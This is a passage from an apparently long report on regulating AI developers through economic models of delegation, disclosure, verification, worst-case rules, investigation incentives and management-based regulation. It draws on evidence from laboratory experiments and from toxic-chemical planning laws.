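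A neutral mediator has no power to decide. It hears the firm's report in private and recommends a decision to the regulator, sometimes adding deliberate noise so that a firm that exaggerates cannot be sure of getting a looser recommendation. Jain and Roy report a 2009 result by Maria Goltsman and colleagues that the best possible mediator reduces the loss to b(1 − b)/3 for a bias b of up to 0.5. At a bias of 0.1 the loss is 0.030, hardly better than asking the firm directly. At 0.3 it is 0.070, and the regulator learns something from a firm that would otherwise have told it nothing. The best cap still does better at every bias below 0.5.

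### What people do in experiments

People in laboratory experiments tend to reveal more than the theory predicts. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) ran the largest recent comparison of asking with delegating. They paid 466 participants at the University of Amsterdam to play managers and workers choosing one of three projects, A, B or C. Only the worker knew which of four states applied. In three states both wanted the same project. In the fourth, the manager earned 120 points from A, 80 from B and 10 from C, while the worker earned 10, 80 and 120. The chance of this conflict was set at 25%, 40% or 60%.

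When managers had to delegate, they could limit the projects open to the worker. The average number they allowed fell from 2.6 to 1.9 to 1.7 as conflict became more likely, a decline that delegation theory predicts. At a 60% chance of conflict, the theory recommends allowing only project A, but more than half of the managers allowed at least two projects.

When managers kept the decision, workers mostly told the truth in the three states where interests agreed. In the conflict state, workers disclosed it or declined to advise in only 2% to 12% of cases. Given a free choice, managers kept the decision 63% of the time when conflict was least likely and 71% when it was most likely, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the only alternative was delegation without limits, managers kept the decision 85% of the time at a 40% chance of conflict and 94% at a 60% chance.

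Managers earned significantly more by asking the worker and keeping the decision than by delegating it, but only at the middle level of conflict. At the highest level, under both arrangements, they earned less on average than they would have by ignoring the worker and always choosing A. Some managers evidently gave too much weight to what workers said or gave them too much freedom to act.

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof also describe an earlier experiment by Lai and Lim (2012), which compared a game in which theory favours asking with one in which it favours delegating. Behaviour largely followed the predictions, but many managers kept the decision in the second game.

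These results don't refute Dessein, because the workers in the Amsterdam experiment had nothing to gain from lying in most states, while a developer with a constant bias, as in his model, wants to exaggerate in all of them. At the two lower levels of conflict, the Amsterdam game even has an equilibrium in which asking beats every form of delegation. It is hard to say which setting is closer to AI. If developers agree with the regulator about most AI models and disagree only about a few that are both lucrative and dangerous, their reports will usually be accurate but will be misleading in the cases that matter most.

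Language models have also played the Crawford and Sobel game. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave eight models the role of the biased sender. The models typically reported the true state plus their bias, so a receiver could subtract the bias to recover the truth. Their messages carried 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the theory's most informative equilibrium. Telling them to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference. The experiment is evidence about language models as advisers, but only weak evidence about the companies that build them, whose staff have more to gain and more time to think about what to disclose.

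Some people dislike lying, and a false statement to a regulator is often also an offence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2009) studies communication when lying has a drawback for the speaker. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof cite his result that such drawbacks can make messages more informative and asking more attractive relative to delegation. A legal penalty has this effect only if someone may eventually discover the lie, so it still depends on facts that an outsider can check.

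### When the firm can prove what it says

The results change if the firm can back its claims with evidence. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that a party may end up revealing everything if it can withhold evidence but not fake it.

A developer with a bias of 0.6 always wants a more permissive decision than the regulator does, and neither discretion nor cheap talk is useful at that level. But suppose the developer can prove its state by handing over its test results, and the regulator at first treats silence as uninformative and responds to it with 0.5. Every developer with a state above 0.5 will then disclose. Those that stay silent have an average state of 0.25, so the regulator lowers its response to 0.25, and every developer with a state above that discloses too. The next response is 0.125, and so on. Economists call this process unravelling, and in the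 end only the developer with the most dangerous possible model has nothing to gain from disclosing, so the regulator can assume that a silent developer has that model.

The argument holds even if no law requires disclosure and the firm's bias is large, but it assumes that disclosure costs nothing, the evidence cannot mislead, and the regulator knows the firm has it.

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) drops the assumption that everyone knows the firm has the evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer has test results, and a developer without any cannot prove that it has none. The regulator then can't tell whether a silent developer has bad results or no results. In the uniform model with a bias of 0.6, unravelling stops at 0.41. Developers disclose results above that level and withhold worse ones, and the regulator allows every silent developer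 0.41, so the most dangerous possible model gets 0.41 instead of 0. Even if 90% of developers have results, the level falls only to 0.24.

A firm may also choose not to test. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), Steven Shavell studied sellers who decide whether to acquire information at a cost that buyers cannot observe. If a seller with bad news stays silent, buyers can mistake it for one that found the information too expensive to get. Requiring firms to disclose whatever they find would prevent this, but it also changes their incentive to test. When disclosure is voluntary, a developer that only wants the most permissive decision gains from testing, because it can publish good results and withhold bad ones. If it must publish everything, testing does not change the expected decision, so the developer may skip it to save money. A duty to disclose therefore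 works better alongside a duty to test.

Disclosure may also burden the firm, for instance by taking months of staff time or revealing trade secrets. Firms with middling results may then stay silent because the more favorable decision they would get by disclosing would not make up for the burden. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* shows that in such cases the receiver, here the regulator, can be worse off when it has better outside information or can hear from additional informed parties. A firm that expects the regulator to learn the truth anyway has less reason to disclose it, and the regulator may lose more from this silence than it gains from the other source.

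### What checking is worth

A perfect check would tell the regulator the exact state and reduce its loss to zero, so the check is worth at most the loss the regulator would otherwise have. For a regulator that would otherwise use the best cap, this is 0.009 at a bias of 0.1 and 0.054 at a bias of 0.3. From a bias of 0.5 upwards, it stays at 1/12, or 0.083, because the regulator can always fall back on the fixed rule. A perfect check is worth more to a regulator that can only ask the firm and cannot commit to a cap. At a bias of 0.1, it is worth 0.031 to that regulator.

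A regulator rarely needs to check everyone. Robert Townsend, in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), considered an investor who can see how well a business did only by paying for an audit. The owner is tempted to report poor results in order to repay less. Under the best contract with predictable audits, the owner makes a fixed payment and the investor audits only if the owner claims to be unable to make it, which is roughly how a loan works. The investor saves money by auditing only the claims that a liar would want to make. If a developer leans towards openness, a regulator following the same approach would audit its claims that a model is safe.

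Marina Halac and Pierre Yared applied this idea to delegation in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (2020). If checking takes few enough resources, the best policy is a cap with an escape clause. The agent may choose anything up to the cap without a check. To go higher, it has to ask for verification, and it then gets the level the principal considers right. A verified exception doesn't encourage every other developer to make the same claim, as one granted on the developer's word would.

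Suppose the bias is 0.2 and each check adds 0.01 to the regulator's loss. In the uniform model, the best cap of this kind is 0.1, so nine developers in ten ask for a check. The regulator's total loss, including checks, is 0.009, compared with 0.029 under the best plain cap. The plain cap is better if each check adds more than about 0.033. With a bias of 0.1, that threshold falls to about 0.009.

When checks cost more, Halac and Yared find that the principal may do best to verify only requests in a middle range and allow some higher ones without a check. This can work because an agent with a modest bias and a low state does not want those higher levels. The policy seems dangerous for AI, since a developer that wants as much openness as possible would request the highest level every time.

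An escape clause also requires the regulator to keep checking. If the checks work, developers ask for a higher level only when the evidence supports it, so inspectors keep confirming what developers told them. A regulator short of money may conclude that the checks are a waste and stop them, and developers will then start to exaggerate.

### Why coarse rules are easier to enforce

Even a regulator that never asks the firm anything has to check whether the firm obeyed. Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer argued in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation* (2001) that a government may prefer a crude restriction to a finely tuned one because breaches of the crude one are easier to detect. Anyone walking past can see that a shop is open on a day when trading is banned, but an inspector needs the shop's accounts to find out whether it paid the right tax on that day's sales. *The Limits of Model-Based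 Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021), a study of bank rules, cites this argument and draws the general lesson that sophisticated rules can backfire when evasion is hard to spot.

In the uniform model, the most finely tuned rule would require each developer to set its permissiveness equal to its state. The regulator would lose nothing if every developer obeyed. But the regulator cannot see the state, so a developer can overstate it by the amount of its bias and choose the permissiveness it prefers. The rule then amounts to full discretion, which is worse for the regulator than a fixed rule if the bias is large.

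A cap is easier to enforce than such a rule because the regulator only has to observe the release. If the law forbids posting a model's weights, a breach is public as soon as someone downloads them. If the law allows posting only for models that score below some threshold on the developer's own tests, the regulator needs the test records and some assurance that the developer tried hard to make the model fail. Many safeguards, such as how closely staff monitor a model in use, are equally hard to observe from outside, so setting a minimum level for them is a coarse rule without the usual advantage of being easy to enforce.

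## What if the regulator cannot estimate the risk, or the firm has not yet studied it?

The delegation models so far assume that the regulator has a reliable prior and that the firm already knows the state. Both assumptions are doubtful for a new kind of AI model. The regulator has few earlier cases from which to judge how often such models are dangerous, and the developer may not know whether its own model is dangerous until it has spent months testing it.

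### Guarding against the worst case

A regulator without a prior cannot work out its average loss, but it can work out its loss in each state and choose the policy whose largest loss is smallest. *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of a policymaker with a novel regulatory problem, who might need this approach. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) merges that work with a second paper and solves the case of squared loss and a constant bias b, where the regulator knows only that the state lies between 0 and 1.

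The largest loss is b² under full discretion and 1/4 under a fixed rule of 0.5, where it occurs at the two ends of the scale. Full discretion is therefore better up to a bias, b, of 1/2, and the fixed rule is better above that. He and colleagues prove that no other set of permitted levels improves on both, unless the regulator chooses the set at random.

A cap doesn't help because it binds only for the safest models, and the regulator still loses b² on the others. Any menu that includes some developer's favourite level has the same problem, since that developer will choose it and the regulator will lose b². If a menu has no such level, either every developer makes the same choice, which makes the menu a fixed rule, or some choose levels so high that the regulator loses more than b².

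A cap of 1 − b has the same worst case as full discretion, so a regulator that partly trusts its prior can add the cap without weakening the guarantee.

Full discretion beats the fixed rule up to a bias of 0.5 here, up from 0.29 for a regulator with a uniform prior, because the regulator now compares largest losses instead of average losses. The fixed rule's largest loss is three times its average loss under the uniform prior, whereas full discretion loses b² on either measure.

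The limit of 0.5 is half the width of the range of possible states, so even rough knowledge of the state changes it. If the regulator could rule out every state below 0.6, the limit would fall to 0.2. The limit is also 0.5 only if being too loose is as bad as being too strict. If being too loose is nine times as bad as being too strict by the same amount, the best fixed rule is 0.25, and full discretion beats it only when the firm's bias is below 0.25.

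### What a lottery adds

The regulator can improve its guarantee by choosing the permitted set at random. He and colleagues give an example with a bias of 1/2, where full discretion and the fixed rule both have a worst case of 1/4. The regulator instead allows only a permissiveness of 0.25 with probability 1/3, and lets the developer choose anything from 0.5 to 1 with probability 2/3.

| Permitted set | Loss at state 0 | Loss at state 0.5 | Loss at state 1 |
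|---|---|---|---|
| Only 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| Anything from 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Random draw between them | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

Because the strict set does badly with safe models and the loose set does badly with dangerous ones, mixing them evens out the losses and lowers the worst-case loss from 1/4 to 3/16.

Randomness can also replace payments. McGovern and colleagues explain that a regulator can make its decision less predictable after some reports than after others. This uncertainty hurts the firm as well as the regulator, so if claiming that an AI model is safe leads to a less predictable decision, the developer of a dangerous model gains less from that claim. The useless paperwork in Ambrus and Egorov's model works in much the same way.

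Under the best random rule, the developer can always choose a low default level, but the regulator never allows levels in a gap just above it. Above the gap, the regulator sometimes allows a range of levels, whose floor and ceiling it draws at random. For a bias of 1/2, the formulas of He and colleagues give a default of about 0.41, a gap that ends at about 0.59, and a worst case of about 0.166. The developer of the most dangerous possible model wants 0.5, which is equally far from both edges of the gap, so it has no reason to leave the default. If the regulator allowed 0.45, that developer would choose it.

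This exact optimum sometimes allows levels above 1, which do not exist on a scale that ends with open weights, so an AI regulator could only approximate it.

The form of the rule also depends on where the two sides disagree. According to He and colleagues, the gap disappears if the developer is nearly as cautious as the regulator about the most dangerous models and becomes more biased as models get safer. The regulator then always allows a range of strict levels and randomizes only the cap.

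The guarantee comes with worse average performance. If the states were uniform, the draw between two sets in the example would lose 0.160 on average, almost twice as much as the fixed rule. He and colleagues also cite work by Jia and by Hu and Li on a regulator that knows only the average state of the distribution. In that case a single range is best again, though its limits may still be random. So a regulator with any reliable evidence about how dangerous models usually are should probably use it.

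A regulator that cannot estimate the risk also has less reason to bundle decisions. Fixing the total permissiveness across two models halved the loss per decision when the states were independent and uniformly distributed. McGovern and colleagues show that a regulator that knows nothing about how the states are related can do no better than treat each decision separately, provided preferences are similar enough across the decisions. Such a regulator cannot rule out that all of a developer's models are equally dangerous, in which case fixing their total permissiveness achieves nothing.

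### Could a public regulator draw lots?

He and his colleagues apply their rule to investment budgets inside firms, where headquarters has fairly wide discretion. A public regulator usually has to give reasons for its decisions. In the United States, for example, courts can set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary. A regulator that held one developer to 0.25 and let another with the same test results go up to 1 could explain the difference only by citing the draw.

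Governments sometimes use lotteries to ration something scarce or to decide whom to inspect. The United States gives out some immigrant visas that way, and tax authorities pick some returns for audit at random. Using a lottery to decide how strict a safety requirement should be seems much harder to defend, and would probably need explicit permission in a statute. It would also be hard to run, since a developer that drew a strict requirement could make small changes to its model and apply again.

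If the regulator can't randomize, it should not use the default and the gap alone. Suppose it permanently allowed 0.41 and everything from 0.59 upwards. With a bias of 1/2, a developer whose state is barely above 0 would choose 0.59, and the regulator would lose about 0.35, more than under the fixed rule. The regulator should instead choose between the fixed rule and discretion, with or without a cap of 1 − b.

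The regulator might still be able to use a version of the approval stage. He and colleagues show that it can run the lottery in steps. It first draws the floor of the higher range and announces it, say at 0.7. The developer then either keeps the default or applies for the higher range, and a second draw decides whether the application succeeds. Unsuccessful applicants get the default, so they lose nothing by applying, and the odds of success don't affect who applies. A regulator could therefore replace the second draw with a review of the evidence. Even a fairly unreliable review should do better than a lottery with the same overall approval rate, as long as it refuses dangerous models more often than safe ones. The floor would still have to vary unpredictably for the original guarantee to hold.

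In another result, which doesn't depend on randomness, He and colleagues show that the regulator needs only an upper bound on the bias, because for any given menu, a firm with a smaller upward bias does the regulator less harm in every state. A regulator that is confident the bias is at most 0.3 can limit its loss to at most 0.09 by giving the firm full discretion. Finding a credible upper bound may be easier than estimating how dangerous a new technology is.

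### Authority as a reason to investigate

Suppose the developer has not yet tested its model and must decide whether testing is worth the expense. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a principal and an agent who each put effort into learning which of several projects are good. The paper distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A principal that has formal authority but has learned nothing will approve whatever an informed agent proposes, as long as their aims are not too far apart, so the agent has real authority.

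Suppose the firm gains 100 from its own favourite project, 50 from the regulator's favourite, and nothing if neither side learns enough to choose one. The regulator learns the facts half the time. If the regulator has formal authority, the firm's research matters only when the regulator has learned nothing. It then raises the firm's payoff from 0 to 100, so it is worth 50 on average. If the firm has formal authority, its research also raises its payoff from 50 to 100 when the regulator has learned the facts, because the firm can choose its own favourite instead of the regulator's. The research is worth 75 on average, so the firm investigates more.

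By delegating, the regulator gives up control of the choice. It also has less reason to investigate the risk itself, because it can no longer impose a decision based on what it finds. After several years of delegating, it may therefore have fewer people capable of making the decision if it wants to take back control.

The argument also implies that a well-informed regulator can discourage the firm from doing research, because the firm expects to be overruled. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct and more effort by the principal makes the agent behave better. An AI regulator would do both kinds of work. Checking that a developer ran the tests it promised is monitoring and should encourage testing, but independently working out how a model ought to be released might discourage it.

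In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole describe a case where delegation reduces research: the agent knows, without investigating, that it will like an option that harms the principal. If such an option is worth 80 to the firm in the example, research under delegation adds only 20, because a firm that learns nothing can still take the 80. Wide release of an untested model could easily be such an option, since the developer may know that customers will pay for the model before knowing what it can do. The paper's solution is to rule out that option in advance or let the principal veto it, so that delegation encourages research again. For AI, this supports giving developers discretion while banning the most permissive choices for untested models.

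Aghion and Tirole also consider a middle course, where the agent goes ahead without approval and the principal can stop the project later at some expense. The principal therefore intervenes only when the stakes are high, so the agent keeps much of its reason to investigate. This could work for paid access to a model, which a regulator can order the developer to suspend, but not for published weights, because people who have downloaded them can keep using them.

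### Removing the middle option

A regulator can also encourage research by choosing which levels to permit. *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (Szalay, 2005) studies an agent that has no bias but bears the full expense of learning the state. Because the agent ignores the value of its knowledge to the principal, it investigates too little.

He starts with an example with three states and three actions. In an AI version, a model needs strict, moderate or loose treatment, with probabilities of 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8. Each side loses 4 if the treatment is one step off and 16 if it is two steps off. A developer that doesn't know which treatment the model needs chooses moderate and expects to lose 3. If it finds out, it loses nothing, so the information is worth 3 to it.

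Suppose the regulator now bans moderate treatment. An ignorant developer must choose one of the extremes and expects to lose 7. An informed developer loses 4 in the moderate state and nothing otherwise, for an average loss of 1. Learning the state is therefore worth up to 6 to the developer. The ban hurts both the informed and the ignorant developer, but it hurts the ignorant one much more.

Szalay finds that the ban reduces the total of both sides' losses and the research expense if that expense is between 3 and 4. Below 3, the developer would investigate anyway. Above 4, the ban does more harm than good. Under the ban, even an informed developer makes the wrong choice in the moderate state, which loses the two sides 2 on average, and adding the research expense brings the total above the 6 they would lose with no ban and no research. In his full model, restrictions help only with agents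 that are already fairly well motivated, because agents that care little about the decision hardly respond and those that care a great deal are motivated enough without them. The best restriction may be small, removing about 4.5% of the possible decisions in one of his examples with uniform states.

The ban, like a cap, works only if the regulator consistently enforces it. If developers expect exceptions, one that has not studied its risk can ask for moderate treatment too, so developers lose the incentive to investigate.

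For AI, the middle options include limited release to vetted customers, which is often sensible under uncertainty. In Szalay's model, an uninformed agent is indifferent between the two extremes. But a developer that leans towards openness would choose the looser one, so removing the middle options could lead to wide releases of models that nobody has studied.

### Why a slight bias can be useful

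Ball and Gao combine the two problems in a model where the agent is biased and must exert effort to acquire information. The agent's effort determines the probability that it learns the state. If it fails, it learns nothing.

For small biases, the best menu has a cap and a gap around the level that the firm would choose if it had learned nothing. In the uniform model with a bias of 0.1, that level is 0.6. If the regulator bans everything between 0.5 and 0.7, a firm that has learned nothing is indifferent between those two levels. Ball and Gao assume that it chooses 0.5, which is also what a regulator with no information would choose.

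| Bias of 0.1 | Full discretion | Full discretion with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's loss if the firm learns the state | 0.0100 | 0.0107 |
| Regulator's loss if the firm learns nothing | 0.0933 | 0.0833 |
| Firm's gain from learning the state | 0.0833 | 0.0927 |

The gap slightly worsens an informed firm's decisions, but it corrects an uninformed firm's bias and raises the value of learning to the firm by about 11%. The best cap is also higher than for a firm that already knew the state, because freedom at the top of the scale is part of the reward for investigating.

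In the uniform model, a menu with a gap is always best when the bias is no more than 1/4. When the bias is larger, the best menu may be an unbroken range with a cap below the ignorant firm's favourite level. This happens when extra incentives have only a weak effect on the firm's effort.

Ball and Gao find that the regulator may prefer a firm with a small bias to one with none. Suppose an unbiased firm faces a gap in its permitted choices from 0.4 to 0.6. If it learns nothing, it has to choose 0.4 or 0.6, although both it and the regulator would prefer 0.5. With a biased firm, the regulator can move the gap upwards so that an uninformed firm chooses something closer to 0.5, while keeping the incentive to learn the same.

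For example, suppose the firm learns the state 80% of the time. With no bias and a gap from 0.4 to 0.6, the regulator's expected loss is 0.0192. With a bias of 0.02 and a gap from 0.42 to 0.62, the loss falls to 0.0188. Once the bias exceeds 0.04, the harm from informed firms' more biased decisions outweighs the benefit.

The effect is therefore small. It also arises only if effort responds strongly enough to incentives, and in Ball and Gao's uniform example the firm bias that the regulator would most prefer never exceeds about 0.045. This is a reason not to spend much on removing a small remaining bias, but it is little reason to favour a developer with a bias of 0.2.

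### Strict limits and the incentive to learn

When the firm's bias is larger, the regulator's two aims conflict. A fixed rule prevents the firm from misusing what it knows, but it also makes the knowledge worthless to the firm, since no test result can change the decision. A cap has the same effect to a lesser degree. In the uniform model, learning the state is worth 0.083 to a firm with full discretion, whatever its bias. The caps that are best when the firm is already informed reduce this value as follows.

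| Bias b | Best cap for an informed firm | Firm's gain from learning the state under that cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.081 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.062 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.021 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.003 |

At a bias of 0.1, the cap hardly affects the firm's reason to investigate. At 0.3, it removes about three-quarters of that reason, and at 0.4 nearly all of it, because the firm will go to the cap in most states whatever it finds. This effect does not depend on disclosure rules, which give a developer a separate motive to avoid tests whose results it would have to disclose.

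The delegation models leave out other reasons developers have to study their AI systems, such as improving the product and avoiding lawsuits. Those reasons may be enough for ordinary faults that customers notice, but they are probably weaker for rare and severe misuse, where most of the harm falls on other people. A regulator can respond to the conflict by setting a looser cap than it would choose for an informed firm, or by keeping the strict cap and ordering the firm to test. The regulator can specify which tests to run, but it can't easily make the staff look hard for a result their employer has no use for.

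## Why do regulators make firms write their own safety plans, and does it work?

A regulator that wants firms to study their own risks can require them to do so. In the United States, meat processors must work out how their production lines could contaminate food, and chemical plants how their equipment could fail, and then write their own plans to prevent it. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) name this approach and ask when it works better than other kinds of rule.

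Regulators can target a firm's planning, its actions or its output. A technology-based rule applies to the firm's actions, for instance by ordering every factory to fit the same filter. A performance-based rule applies to the output. It might limit how much of a pollutant leaves the chimney and let the factory decide how to comply. Management-based regulation applies to the planning. The firm has to analyse its risks, choose its safeguards and record both, and some laws also require it to follow its plan. In delegation theory's terms, the firm has discretion over its safeguards but must investigate before using that discretion.

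The food industry's version is HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points). A meat plant charts its process, lists what could go wrong at each step and identifies the points where it can remove or reduce a hazard. For each point, it sets a limit and decides how often to check that the limit is met and what staff will do if it isn't. It also keeps records for government inspectors. Official guides give examples, but the plant chooses its own limits.

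### When required planning suits the problem

A performance-based rule works only if the government can measure an output without great expense. Technology-based rules suit firms that are similar and whose methods change slowly. Otherwise, a single prescription is wasteful for some firms and too weak for others. Coglianese and Lazer think the case for required planning is strongest where neither condition holds.

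In food safety, for example, inspectors traditionally judged meat by sight and smell, which can't detect microbes, and laboratory results can arrive after the plant has had to ship the meat. Plants also vary a great deal. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) remarked that no two juice processors use the same source of ingredients, the same technique or identical buildings.

Stavins and Miller add, in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), that required planning is more likely to be good value when the size of the risk is uncertain. Severe harm from AI seems to meet all these conditions. A regulator can't wait for disasters to happen and then count them, and developers change their methods too quickly for a list of approved techniques to stay useful for long.

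Coglianese and Lazer nevertheless call the benefits "just potential". The firm's better knowledge helps the public only if the firm plans with the public's interests in mind and then carries out the plan even where that loses the firm money. The regulator would also struggle to check whether the firm does either. It chose this kind of rule because it could neither measure the results nor say what the firm should do, and the same lack of knowledge makes it hard to tell a good plan from a bad one.

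### When a firm plans and then does nothing

Coglianese and Lazer model the firm's decision in two stages. The firm first decides whether to plan, knowing what planning costs. If it doesn't plan, it faces an expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If it does plan, it learns how much it would gain or lose by carrying out the plan. It then either carries out the plan or faces a second expected penalty for ignoring it.

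Suppose planning costs a plant $50,000. There is a 25% chance that it reveals a change that would earn the plant $100,000, perhaps by wasting less material. Otherwise, it reveals a change that would protect the public but cost the plant $200,000. The plant's choices then depend on the two penalties as follows (amounts in thousands of dollars).

| Penalty for not planning | Penalty for ignoring the plan | Plant's expected result if it plans | What the plant does |
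|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −25 | Does not plan |
| 60 | 0 | −25 | Plans, but makes only the profitable change |
| 60 | 150 | −138 | Does not plan |
| 150 | 150 | −138 | Plans, but makes only the profitable change |
| 200 | 250 | −175 | Plans and makes whichever change it finds |

The plant makes a plan and then ignores it when the penalty for not planning is large enough to make it plan, but the penalty for ignoring the plan is smaller than its loss from carrying it out. With penalties of 60 and 0, this happens three times out of four. If the regulator then raises the second penalty to 150, the plant stops planning, because a plan would probably expose it to that larger penalty. Coglianese and Lazer warn of a similar effect where a law enforces only the plans that firms have chosen to make.

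The penalties a regulator needs therefore depend on how far the firm's interests overlap with the public's. Massachusetts requires factories to plan reductions in their use of toxic chemicals but does not require them to carry out the plans. The theory is that factories will find savings they would never have looked for. In one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. The HACCP food safety rules penalize plants both for failing to plan and for failing to follow the plan. Investigators have difficulty tracing an illness to a particular plant, so a plant has too little to gain from preventing it. Coglianese and Lazer think cases that need both penalties are probably the most common.

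Even the penalties in the last row fail if the plant can hide what it found. If it does the analysis, discovers the expensive change and leaves it out of the plan, its expected loss falls from 175 to 25 and neither penalty applies. As in Dye's model of disclosure, the regulator can't distinguish a firm that found nothing from one that hid what it found. Coglianese and Lazer point out that the hazards only an expert insider would notice are the main reason to involve the firm, and also the easiest to conceal.

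A regulator can approve plans in advance, as Canada does for fish processors. The FDA, which has fewer resources, checks plans only after firms have put them into use. A regulator can also require firms to hire private auditors, but an auditor has some reason to please the client who pays. More detailed planning requirements are easier to enforce, but they gradually remove the flexibility that justified letting firms write their own plans. Massachusetts asks only for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find reductions, whereas the EPA's rule on chemical accidents lists eight matters that a plant's operating procedures must cover.

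How often inspectors need to visit depends on the safeguard. An occasional visit is enough to confirm that a food plant has installed a refrigerator, but not that staff regularly clean the surfaces properly, because they may do so only when an inspector is there. Many of an AI developer's safeguards, such as reading monitoring alerts, are more like cleaning because staff have to keep doing them.

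### Firms that misjudge their own risks

In this model, the firm knows what it found and weighs it against the penalties. Bamberger (2006), in *Regulation as Delegation*, thinks many failures happen in another way. He compares firms to federal agencies, which fill in the details when Congress passes a vague statute. When an agency tells firms to protect customers' data or manage the risks of trading derivatives, it leaves the details to them, so Bamberger concludes that they too are exercising delegated public authority. An agency using such authority has to show that it reasoned soundly, served the law's purposes and left a record others can review, but firms mostly face monitoring and the threat of punishment, which he considers poor tools for overseeing judgement.

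Bamberger's main worry is that the structures and routines a company uses to work efficiently can filter out the risks the regulator cares about. They direct staff attention to what matters for the company's core goals, so staff can miss those risks without anyone intending it. He expects this to be worst where the regulator's goals conflict with the company's core goals.

He cites the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which was led by two Nobel-winning economists and badly underestimated its own risks. In a survey after the fraud at the energy company Enron, 46% of corporate directors said their organizations had no formal process for identifying risk, and another 17% were not sure. Cases like these suggest that firms misjudge risks in ways that hurt themselves. But individuals inside a firm may have calculated well enough for themselves, since a trader can keep the bonus from a bet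 that later ruins the company.

In the uniform model, misjudgement can lead a developer to the same choice as bias. Suppose a developer wants what the regulator wants, but its routines lose some of the warning signs, so it believes the state is 0.5 when it is 0.3. It then chooses a permissiveness of 0.5, as would a developer that judged the state correctly but had a bias of 0.2. If the developer makes the same error in every state, a cap limits the damage as well as it would for bias. If it mainly loses bad news, its errors will be largest for the most dangerous models, where a cap doesn't bind.

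Other remedies depend more on the diagnosis. A regulator that blames self-interest would raise penalties and audit the claims a dishonest firm would want to make. This does little about a developer that sincerely believes it is complying, and it can't make that developer disclose a danger the developer hasn't noticed. A regulator that accepts Bamberger's diagnosis would try to change how the firm makes decisions. He proposes rules that direct the attention of particular people inside the firm, and sees promising examples in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which expanded US securities regulation after Enron. He also recommends better use of outside monitors and wants agencies to act as educators.

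Requiring firms to plan is also partly a remedy for misjudgement, because it makes managers consider risks they would otherwise have overlooked. It could therefore help even when penalties are weak. But the staff who write the plan may rely on the same routines that caused the firm to lose the information.

The two approaches can also conflict. If a regulator punishes firms for what it finds in their internal documents, staff have a reason not to write warnings down, and then both the regulator and the firm's managers know less. Coglianese and Lazer mention that the US government has tried to reassure firms that it will generally not use their environmental audits against them.

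### Evidence from pollution planning

The best evidence on whether planning requirements work comes from toxic chemicals. In the 1990s, 14 US states began to require factories to plan how to control them. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear 2007) used the differences between states to study just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over time. Plants that had to plan reduced their toxic releases more than other plants did, and were more likely to change their processes to create less pollution. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* (Coglianese and Nash) puts the reduction at nearly 60,000 pounds relative to comparable facilities. That figure doesn't measure harm, because a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another.

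Good managers may both plan well and pollute less, a common problem in this research that comparing states helps to address. Coglianese and Nash describe Robert Kagan's study of pulp and paper mills in four countries, which found that mills with committed, systematic managers had better environmental records. If commitment is what matters, forcing reluctant managers to write plans may not reduce pollution. Bennear's result is some evidence against that view, because the state laws applied to reluctant managers too.

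The data still have a weakness, because plants report their own releases, and only for chemicals they use above a certain amount. The Massachusetts General Laws' *Threshold Amounts for Toxic or Hazardous Substances* (2021) set the threshold at 25,000 pounds a year for most substances that a plant manufactures or processes, and at 1,000 pounds for the more hazardous ones. A plant that cuts its use of a chemical from 26,000 pounds to 24,000 can stop reporting it, and all its releases of that chemical disappear from the data.

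Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, examined this problem using Massachusetts records. Stavins and Miller, describing the research while it was under way, say that up to 40% of the state's apparent decline in releases may come from plants dropping below the reporting thresholds. Other states have similar thresholds, so this distorts the 14-state comparison only if planning pushes more plants below them.

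The Massachusetts programme, created by a law that took effect in 1990, has the longest record. Under the law, facilities must report every year, pay a fee and plan every two years (Massey 2007, *The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act*). *Program assessment at the 20 year mark* reports that use of toxic chemicals fell by 40% and on-site releases by 91% from 1990 to 2005, for the sectors and chemicals that the law covered throughout. For a second group, which it followed from 2000 to 2008, use fell by 20% and on-site releases by 52%.

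The improvement continued for many years, but these figures have no comparison group. Coglianese and Lazer note that many other New England states without a comparable law also had better-than-average declines in toxic emissions. Even if the Massachusetts law caused much of the decline, the reports and fees may have contributed as much as the plans.

In *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, Bui and Kapon (2011) later evaluated a wider set of state pollution-prevention programmes. They followed nearly 6,500 plants from 1988 to 2003 and found that the programmes reduced the average plant's annual releases by 11% to 15%. They studied technical advice, training, grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for not reporting, so the study doesn't directly test compulsory planning.

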